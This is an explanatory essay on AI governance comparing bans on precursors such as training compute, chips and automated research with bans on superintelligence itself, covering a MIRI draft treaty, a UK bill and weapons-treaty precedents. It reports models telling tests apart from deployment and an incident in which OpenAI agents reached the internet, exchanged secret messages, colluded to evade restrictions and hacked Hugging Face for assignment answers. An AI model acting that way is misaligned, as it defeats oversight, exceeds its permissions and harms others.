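# Banning the Steps Toward Dangerous AI Rather Than the Result

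## What it means to ban a step rather than a result

Some campaigners and legislators want to prohibit the most dangerous forms of artificial intelligence. They can propose banning either the feared result or a step that developers take toward it. A bill unveiled in September 2026 by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the result. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that is substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban a step. It would require states to forbid any training run of more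 than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, regardless of what the finished system could do.

An official enforcing the ban on superintelligence has to show that a system is superintelligent or that someone was trying to make it so. Under the limit on training runs, the official has to count operations, which is much easier to settle in court. But a large run may produce something harmless, and a small run may produce something dangerous.

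The end state is the result that a rule's drafters want to prevent. A precursor is an input, activity or capability that helps bring about the end state, and a precursor ban prohibits it whether or not the end state follows. Drafters often combine a precursor ban with a ban on the end state. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links the two with a legal presumption. Signatories would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intentions.

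### The chain from inputs to harm

Developers gather inputs, chiefly chips, data and skilled staff, and use them for activities, chiefly training and research. These activities produce systems with certain capabilities, and a person using such a system, or the system acting on its own, may then do harm. A rule can apply at any of these stages.

The chips are specialised processors, known as GPUs or TPUs, that perform many calculations at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months. Sanders targeted computing power in March 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in use, but anyone who owned more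 than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Rules can also apply to staff. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking key researchers' activities as a possible measure. Data is harder to restrict because much of it comes from the open internet.

Training turns these inputs into a model. Most current models are neural networks, which are large sets of connected processing nodes. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and during training, software repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes. Developers begin with pre-training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training they refine it, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. The finished weights are a file. Anyone with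 a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and developers cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the total is a count, not a speed:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per chip per second × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

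An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single chip about 80 years, 16 chips about five years and 1,000 chips about a month. The 16-chip limit therefore backs up the limit on training, because anyone who stayed below 16 chips outside the monitored facilities would need years to complete a forbidden run. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft.

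A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, does not have to be a ban. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would subject their developers to oversight but leave them free to train. The Institute for Law & AI argues for this kind of use in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, where the threshold is a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

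A limit on training alone leaves open another route to stronger systems, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

A rule can also name what a system is able to do, as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal, does for skills such as hacking and manipulation. Such rules rely on capability evaluations, which are systematic tests of a model's abilities, and apply above a capability threshold, a level of measured ability. Evaluators usually test a model after training, when its weights already exist. Test results can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues found that performance before release does not reliably predict performance in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish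 a test from real deployment.

A ban on superintelligence also belongs at the capability link, at its far end. It prohibits a result, but it is meant to apply before anyone gets hurt. Some proposals would apply only after the harm occurs. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) criticises drafts that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule triggered by extinction could not be enforced, because nobody would be alive to enforce it.

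### When AI systems do the research

The chain can also loop back. Bengio and colleagues attribute progress at the frontier to compute, data and better algorithms. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving algorithms. Automated AI research means AI systems doing a substantial part of that work. If a new model is a better researcher than the last, it can help produce its successor sooner, and the successor may be better again. A company can run many copies of a model at once, which it cannot do with an engineer.

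It is uncertain how much this would speed up progress. Researchers have to test ideas, which takes chips and time, and it can be long before they know whether a change to an algorithm helped. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, with evidence from before December 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 percent among "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records.

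More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of scientific progress, and Anthropic said that humans still drove model development. *RSI Is the New AGI* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI) reports that Anthropic sketched three futures and thought the most likely was that AI-aided engineering would keep accelerating while people kept control of the research. Others in the industry sound more worried. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reprinted a 2026 statement that warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Its signatories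 include chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The loop could shorten the time between a precursor and the end state, perhaps to months. It could also yield algorithms efficient enough to make up for restricted hardware, which is why Scher and colleagues want a halt before such systems exist.

### Four questions about any precursor

How well a ban on a precursor works depends on whether the end state requires it. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, so a ban on producing it blocks every route to a bomb for a state with no stockpile. Where another route exists, a ban mostly shifts effort to it. Large-scale computing power looked close to necessary for dangerous AI when Scher and colleagues wrote, and they believed their limits on it would suffice if states adopted them promptly. But they conceded that a different approach to AI might need far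 less computing power, and that their agreement would not be robust if that approach succeeded.

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping a rule, requires that outsiders can observe the banned step. Distant seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but a physicist can work out an equation unseen. AI chips are fairly easy to observe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most of them and that TSMC makes them on machines available only from ASML, so inspectors would know where to start. Research is harder to observe, so the MIRI team relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for that part.

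Banning a step can also restrict its legitimate uses. Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose but is also a raw material for methamphetamine, so many governments restrict its sale without banning it. Chips have legitimate uses too. MIRI says a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. A rule covering clusters of that size will affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence.

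Banning an earlier step usually leaves more time to act. A ban on stockpiling explosives may give the police weeks to intervene, while a ban on only lighting the fuse gives them seconds. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need, once it had decided to break the rules, to reach the result the rules are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time by leaving chips in existence. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories, but they judged that the benefits of existing AI were worth the risk.

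A drafter will rarely get good answers to all four questions. Moving a rule toward the inputs leaves more time to respond and usually makes cheating easier to detect, but it also restricts more harmless activity. Moving it toward the end state restricts less of that activity, but means acting late and on evidence that may be disputed.

### Five ways a ban erodes

Erosion is the weakening of a rule over time, and it can happen without anyone striking out a word.

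Lawyers can narrow a ban by persuading regulators or courts that its text does not cover what their client is doing. Hernández expects company lawyers to treat an AI ban much as multinationals treat tax law, keeping to the letter while defeating most of the purpose. If the ban limits training runs, they can argue about what counts as one run. A developer might stop just under the limit and call the next stage a new project. To try to prevent this, the Office of Rep. Trahan counts the original run together with any later substantial modification, and MIRI sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. A ban worded in terms of superintelligence leaves lawyers more to argue about, because superintelligence has no unit of measurement.

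An exemption weakens a rule by permitting some of what the rule would otherwise prohibit. The EU's AI Act, as Hernández notes, prohibits real-time biometric identification in public places but makes limited exceptions for the police. An exemption that is sensible when legislators write it may still undermine the rule later, if more of the prohibited activity comes to be carried out under it. MIRI's draft would let its technical body authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, so the strength of that ban would depend partly on how often the body did so.

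Technical change can make the forbidden step unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a system that now takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ FLOP, their limit, in two years, without anyone breaking a rule. This is a particular weakness of precursor bans, since a ban on the end state applies whichever route a developer takes. Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, if the law lets them. In comments on a Californian policy report, LawAI warned that a law without a way to update its definitions may soon stop covering its target, and that this should be expected by default.

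Inspectors cannot help much when a party breaks the rule openly, because there is nothing to uncover. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for catching secret violations would not prevent open ones, and for those they look to export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. A single breach need not end the rule, but if the other parties do not respond, the next government to consider a breach will have less to fear.

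Repeal ends a rule lawfully, and the equivalent in a treaty is withdrawal. Under MIRI's draft, a state could leave on 12 months' notice, and the remaining parties could use that year to ensure it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. A moratorium, a prohibition meant to last for a set time or until stated conditions are met, can also end without repeal. If the conditions have truly been met, the rule has served its purpose rather than eroded. Sanders's data centre moratorium would last until the enactment of legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", so a weak law that somebody declared sufficient could end it early.

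## The case for banning precursors

The lawyer Katalina Hernández made a legal case for banning precursors in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, published in September 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where many writers fear that AI could cause human extinction. She wants an AGI ban but argued that campaigners were asking for one that no court could apply in time.

### Why a ban needs measurable steps

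A ban triggered by extinction comes too late, but that is not by itself a reason to ban precursors. Officials could enforce a ban on superintelligence before any catastrophe if they recognised such a system, or a project to build one, early enough. The rest of her case is about what happens when officials have only a vague definition of superintelligence to work from.

Laws often use vague terms, and another forum member, TsviBT, had asked whether vagueness was really a problem for an AGI ban. Hernández answered that ordinary law can tolerate mistakes. A court that convicts someone of murder instead of manslaughter has done something terrible, but society survives it. Murder also carries a prison sentence, so few people test how close to it they can legally get.

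She expected legislators to model an AGI ban on the EU's AI Act instead. That law prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those that score people's social behaviour, and it punishes violations mainly with fines. It does not stop a company from building such a system and keeping it in-house. This would be a serious gap for superintelligence, which might escape its developers' control before anyone sold it. Fines also do little to deter rich companies. She wrote that data protection officers in Europe commonly conclude that a large firm can weigh a fine against the profit from breaking the rule. Her rough guess was that multinationals get away with about 80 percent of the tax avoidance that legislators want to prevent, and she thought similar levels of evasion would be unacceptable under an AGI ban.

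Hernández therefore wants strict liability for crossing a measurable threshold. Under strict liability, a court can find against a company without proof that anyone meant to break the rule or was careless. She offers several precedents. In US export control, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security measures. European manufacturers are liable for a defective product even if they took every possible care. Product liability is the weakest of these precedents for her purpose, because it arises only after a product has hurt someone, and she needs courts to act before anyone is hurt.

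She suggested that the law might name, for example, an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Her model was nuclear law, which specifies quantities such as eight kilograms of plutonium. She also wanted precision for a political reason, arguing that states are unlikely to halt all frontier development and so would reject a ban that left no room for beneficial work.

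If people worried about AI did not write these definitions, she warned, policymakers would regulate whatever was easiest to measure, probably by capping training compute, and companies would then design their projects around the cap. This exposes a tension in her argument, because she wants a limit as definite as a weight of plutonium, and compute can be measured that way but deception, which is closer to the danger, cannot. When a reader pressed her, she conceded that a hard limit on chips was at least workable, though imperfect and possible to bypass.

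### Objections from her readers

That reader had doubted that the problem was common, writing that most proposals for a ban already used training compute or chips. Hernández conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had been referring to the language of advocacy. Her criticism does apply better to slogans than to the longer drafts, whose writers have mostly tried to name precursors.

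Another reader thought slogans were harmless, because campaigners in the United States had demanded an assault weapons ban and legislators had supplied the details. Hernández agreed that the details made that law usable, since it listed specific models, features and magazine sizes. But a third reader argued that the ban did little to reduce gun violence, because many of the listed features made a rifle look military without making it more deadly, while powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Whether or not that is fair to the law, her argument doesn't account for thresholds that are clear but miss the danger.

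The same reader wanted governments to publish a list of forbidden activities and add that any new route to superintelligence was also forbidden. The United States and China would enforce the ban, with force if necessary. The reader pointed out that controls on nuclear material ultimately rest on sanctions and military strikes, and that clever lawyers seldom settle those disputes. Hernández replied that a ban written this way would fail because companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever governments signed. People she knew had worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI and had watched successive versions get weaker after comments from the large AI companies. The disagreement is partly about who has to be restrained, since a catch-all may work between governments that can threaten each other, but a company in court will exploit every ambiguity.

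A lawyer working in Tokyo questioned even that. The lawyer wrote that Japan's tax authority keeps its rules ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes explanations of its approach but does not treat them as binding if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Multinationals dislike the system. If the description is accurate, a vague rule can deter companies when a competent and trusted authority enforces it. Hernández worried that companies would respond by moving their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules, but they could do the same under a precise national ban.

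One reader argued for starting with a deliberately broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improved, because the industry's lobby might grow stronger while drafters searched for a perfect definition. Hernández agreed that nobody should wait for perfection.

### The MIRI agreement

Two months after her post, MIRI published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues built around compute, the measure she distrusted. The draft also includes limits on research to cover part of what compute misses. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council would start small so that it could change the rules quickly.

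Neither the United States nor China could achieve much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if America halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but restrained nobody else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The drafters therefore seek worldwide membership. They expect to attract other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and to sanction those that refuse to join. They assume that Washington and Beijing will not trust each other, so each would also gather its own evidence of the other's compliance.

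The draft would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. The coalition could change it later. People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to work out whether a given group of chips was running a model or training one.

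The restrictions cover research that advances toward superintelligence, mainly research on better algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training AI models on ordinary computers would presumably be forbidden even if it made the models no more capable, because inspectors would have no specialised chips to track. Member states would ban the restricted research by law.

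Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrow, but applying them requires a kind of judgement that the training limit does not. Whether a paper on cheaper training is a step toward superintelligence depends on what other people later do with it. The drafters thought time might be short and cited forecasters whose median dates for AI able to automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

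Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also create openings for authoritarian power, though they think the present course is riskier in that respect. They accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Much of their case depends on that estimate and on their belief that AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, will not be solved in time. Someone who thinks alignment is tractable has much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

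They also doubted whether the agreement could happen. The political will did not exist when they wrote, and they warned that delay would make verification harder as chips spread and supply chains loosened. They suggested that governments build up to the full agreement in stages.

### The UK bill

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill takes a different approach to precursors and does not cap compute. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to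 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, and few pass without government backing, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government refused to back the bill on the day it was introduced, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel has also argued that AI safety must be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

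The government has moved closer to him on that point. On 30 November Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to build itself without human control, and he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The bill would ban that kind of automated research outright. Burnham's proposals in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) do not include a ban and rely on openness about risks, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers.

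The details below come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft. The bill that Sobel introduced seems close to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes a definition of superintelligence that matches the draft's except for one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". It also describes the same main parts, which are curbs on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty on the government to seek a global ban. The drafters may still have changed penalties or other details over the summer.

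The draft bans superintelligent systems as well as their precursors. It defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A prosecutor might struggle to prove that about an unfinished system, which is one reason the precursor rules matter. ControlAI divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants and treats each differently.

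A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input. The Home Secretary would have to list compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI, and could add others. The draft requires monitoring of resources but sets no general limit on them, so it avoids the compute cap that Hernández warned about. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers, such as the operators of big data centres, which would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, that suspected someone of using its chips for an offence would have to report it, much as banks must report suspicious payments.

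A precursor skill is an ability whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring enough money to pay for infrastructure, services or staff
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological or nuclear weapons

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. A person who merely gives the system access or carries out its instructions does not count as controlling it. The definition of manipulation excludes persuading people to express opinions that human rights law protects.

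Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in these skills. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it meaningful, given the evidence available at the time. The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules, but under the draft they must at least require developers to filter relevant material out of their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and watch for other abilities that might transfer to them. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to tell Parliament what threats they address, how each precaution helps, and why the rules go no further than necessary. The rules would be reviewed at least every six months, so methods that stop working could be replaced fairly quickly. But the frequent reviews and the Home Secretary's broad discretion would also give companies regular opportunities to lobby.

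An accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names automated AI research as an accelerant and bans it outright. The ban covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy" when they choose research questions, design or train other systems, generate training data or develop AI chips. A system acts with material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI do most of the work as long as its staff approved every stage beforehand.

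The main duties carry very different penalties.

| Section | What it prohibits | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development | Intention or recklessness | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| 12 | Failing to monitor or report on precursor resources | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A proportionate civil penalty |
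| 13 | Failing to take the required precautions over skills | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine that the Home Secretary would set |
| 14 | Automated AI research | Intention | The same as for section 7 |

Recklessness under section 7 has two elements. The accused's work must have carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence or helping someone produce it. The accused must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The draft makes both elements easier to prove. A court would presume the substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. If the accused had also neglected a required precaution connected with the risk, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

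The draft does much of what Hernández asked for. Its offences apply to development, which the EU's AI Act does not cover, and executives could go to prison for them. Section 13 comes close to strict liability. But the draft has no decisive threshold like eight kilograms of plutonium. The Home Secretary may set numerical thresholds for skills, but a test score above a threshold would be evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive proof, and each side in a trial could call its own expert.

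### A model that hacks in order to defend

Suppose a London laboratory wants to help hospitals and banks find weaknesses in their networks before criminals do. It trains a model by rewarding it for breaking into practice networks, and the model's success rate rises from 20 to 60 percent. Clients must give permission before the model tests their systems, and an engineer supervises every test.

Its lawyers would first ask whether the model has a precursor skill. The draft refers to gaining "unauthorised" access independently, but these clients have agreed to the tests and an engineer is watching. Neither fact is likely to help much, because the definition covers what the system can do, not how its owner uses it. A model that can break into the network of a hospital that has consented can usually break into one that hasn't, and it may work just as well without the engineer. An expert would almost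 certainly call the jump from 20 to 60 percent material.

The laboratory would then face the most serious charge in the bill. Section 7 treats any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Prosecutors could argue that they need to prove only that the laboratory meant to make its model better at hacking, not that anybody wanted superintelligence or that the model was anywhere near it. The defensive purpose would not help, since the draft rules out a defence based on intended benefits "of any kind". Because the charge could bring a life sentence, a judge might look for a narrower reading, but the plain wording favours the prosecution.

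The draft is harsher on precursor skills than its division into three classes suggests. Section 13 appears to allow work that involves these skills if developers take precautions, with a fine for those who do not. But Section 7 makes deliberately improving the skills punishable on the same scale as building superintelligence, so in practice the precautions would mostly apply to unintended improvements.

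If the laboratory had instead trained its model only to find and repair software errors, and the model had become better at hacking as a side effect, the charge of intentional facilitation would probably fail, leaving recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk because the model's hacking had improved. The verdict would then depend on whether the laboratory had tested for the side effect, heeded warnings and followed the Home Secretary's rules on skills that transfer. Extra precautions would count in its favour if they made superintelligence less likely to emerge. Selling the model only to vetted security firms would probably not count, because that only limits how people use the finished model.

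Section 13 would matter in the original case too. The rules it requires must stop developers from rewarding behaviour that builds a precursor skill, which is exactly what the laboratory's training method does. The laboratory might argue that protecting hospitals is a reasonable excuse, since the draft excludes benefits as a defence only to the intentional offence in section 7. The clause that sets the fine also mistakenly cites section 13(7), which deals with ministerial reviews, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Defence lawyers would quickly notice the error, though Parliament could easily correct it.

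The laboratory would also commit the section 14 offence, regardless of what the model could do, if it let AI agents choose the experiments and adjust the training without a person approving each stage.

Individual engineers would be at risk along with the company, because the draft treats anyone who takes part in an offence as having committed it. To defend themselves, engineers would have to prove that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about the offence and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. That would be nearly impossible for someone who knew the project was meant to improve hacking. A judge would consider their seniority in sentencing. On conviction, the court would also have to confiscate the tools and products of the offence and, in most cases, destroy them. It is unclear whether that includes this model, because the clause covers items used in or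 produced by the development of a superintelligent system.

The Home Secretary could order the laboratory to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order, if the model's hacking ability was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The government would not need to wait for a trial, and the laboratory need not have broken any rule. This power to act on warning signs is a large part of why supporters favour precursor bans, but it also gives a minister considerable control over lawful research.

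The draft has no licence or exemption for defensive work, and its prohibitions bind the state as well as private companies. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the Budget had added £500 million to a package that includes AI-powered cyber defences. The ban could cover any part of that programme that involved teaching models to break into networks on their own. Parliament could add an exemption, but it would have to decide who qualified as a defender, and a model trained under the exemption would be just as dangerous if stolen.

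The hospitals and banks could still buy a similar model from an American company, because work done wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence under the draft, and its ban on operating AI covers only superintelligent systems. The London laboratory could not escape the law just by renting a data centre abroad, because if its staff kept designing the training from London, a substantial part of the work would still take place in Britain. It would have to move the project itself abroad. To address that, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide agreement with similar prohibitions.

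## The case for banning the result itself

A law that banned only superintelligence would not affect the London laboratory, because the ability to break into practice networks clearly does not make a model superior to humans at nearly everything. Supporters of this kind of ban think it should apply only to people trying to build superintelligence, not to the much larger number working on capabilities that could contribute to it.

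They also worry that a list of precursors would leave some out. In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A list of dangerous activities written that June might not have included a message board shared by agents. If superintelligence came from many ordinary models cooperating, a limit on the size of each training run could miss it, but a ban on superintelligence itself would still apply.

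A plainly stated aim also helps in court, because judges often interpret an unclear clause by considering what legislators were trying to achieve. A company that had split one training run into five would find it hard to argue that Congress meant to let it build superintelligence that way.

A law can ban a result and leave regulators to set the numbers later. The US Clean Air Act doesn't specify how much soot is too much. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the agency has revised its limits several times. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that arrangement in 2001. Congress could likewise ban superintelligence and leave an expert agency to decide which test results count as evidence of it. It would have to give the agency that power explicitly, because in 2024 American judges stopped deferring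 to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The agency would also have less evidence than pollution regulators, who had hospital records and death rates, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Hernández's objection, that no court could apply such a vague ban in time, would remain unanswered until the agency issued its rules.

### Two public appeals

The best-known demand for a ban on the result itself is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would keep it until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

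More than 100,000 people have signed. The early signatories were a varied group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time, and 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

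That group seems unlikely to agree on a limit of 10²⁴ operations. People who disagree about chips, research and China can still agree about the result they fear, and that agreement gives legislators a reason to start work. But signing a sentence is easy. The Statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. It also calls for a moratorium, although newspapers often called it a ban, and the conditions for lifting it could be difficult to meet. Building a superintelligence might be the only way to get some of the evidence that it can be controlled, in which case the moratorium would be permanent in practice.

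A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. They left the choice of prohibitions to governments but suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. Mass surveillance is itself a harm, while self-copying is closer to a precursor, so the Call doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate over whether to ban dangerous results or the steps toward them.

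The deadline has made little impression in Washington. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Naming the result makes a ban's purpose clear to its opponents too, and some of them want to achieve that result.

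### Biological and chemical weapons

Two arms-control treaties offer the best precedent for a broad prohibition whose details come later. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to make weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The convention contains no list of forbidden germs. A government may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but only in quantities that the testing justifies.

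Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, and it has remained useful as biology has advanced. Scientists were only beginning to splice genes when diplomats finished the text in 1972. The treaty covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applied to engineered microbes without an amendment, whereas a list written in 1972 would have needed constant additions. Its members have confirmed at their review conferences that it covers engineered microbes.

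The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost from the start. It was one of the three governments that officially kept the text, yet around the time it ratified, it was setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on germ weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty has no inspectorate. The United States could only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted what had happened.

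Negotiators later spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The American government rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

Apart from the problem of secrecy, a rule about purposes can leave room for dispute even when everyone knows the facts. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, since they wanted to learn how well the bomb would spread its contents. Critics replied that the treaty prohibits such devices and makes no exception for studying an enemy's weapons. The London laboratory would have a similar dispute with its prosecutors.

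The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, keeps the general purpose criterion and adds the machinery that the older treaty lacks. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in suitable types and quantities. Attached to that broad ban are three lists, or schedules, that rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

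- Nerve agents such as sarin are on the strictest list, and a member state may hold no more than one tonne of everything on that list combined.
- The middle list includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ink and which is also one step away from mustard gas.
- Phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics factories now use in bulk, is on the most lenient list.

Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must declare them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the sites. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors had checked the destruction.

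The lists alone would not have been enough. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret decades earlier. The Novichok was not on any of the lists, but the broad ban covered it anyway. In November 2019 members agreed to add Novichoks to the strictest list, the first time they had added any chemical.

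Syria shows the limits of both parts. It joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in March 2017. The treaty's schedules don't list chlorine because water companies depend on it, so routine inspections would not have found it, though using it as a weapon was still illegal. The investigators published their finding about three years after the attacks, far sooner than the Sverdlovsk question was settled. This comparison makes the chemical treaty look somewhat better than it is, since bombing a town is harder to hide than a laboratory.

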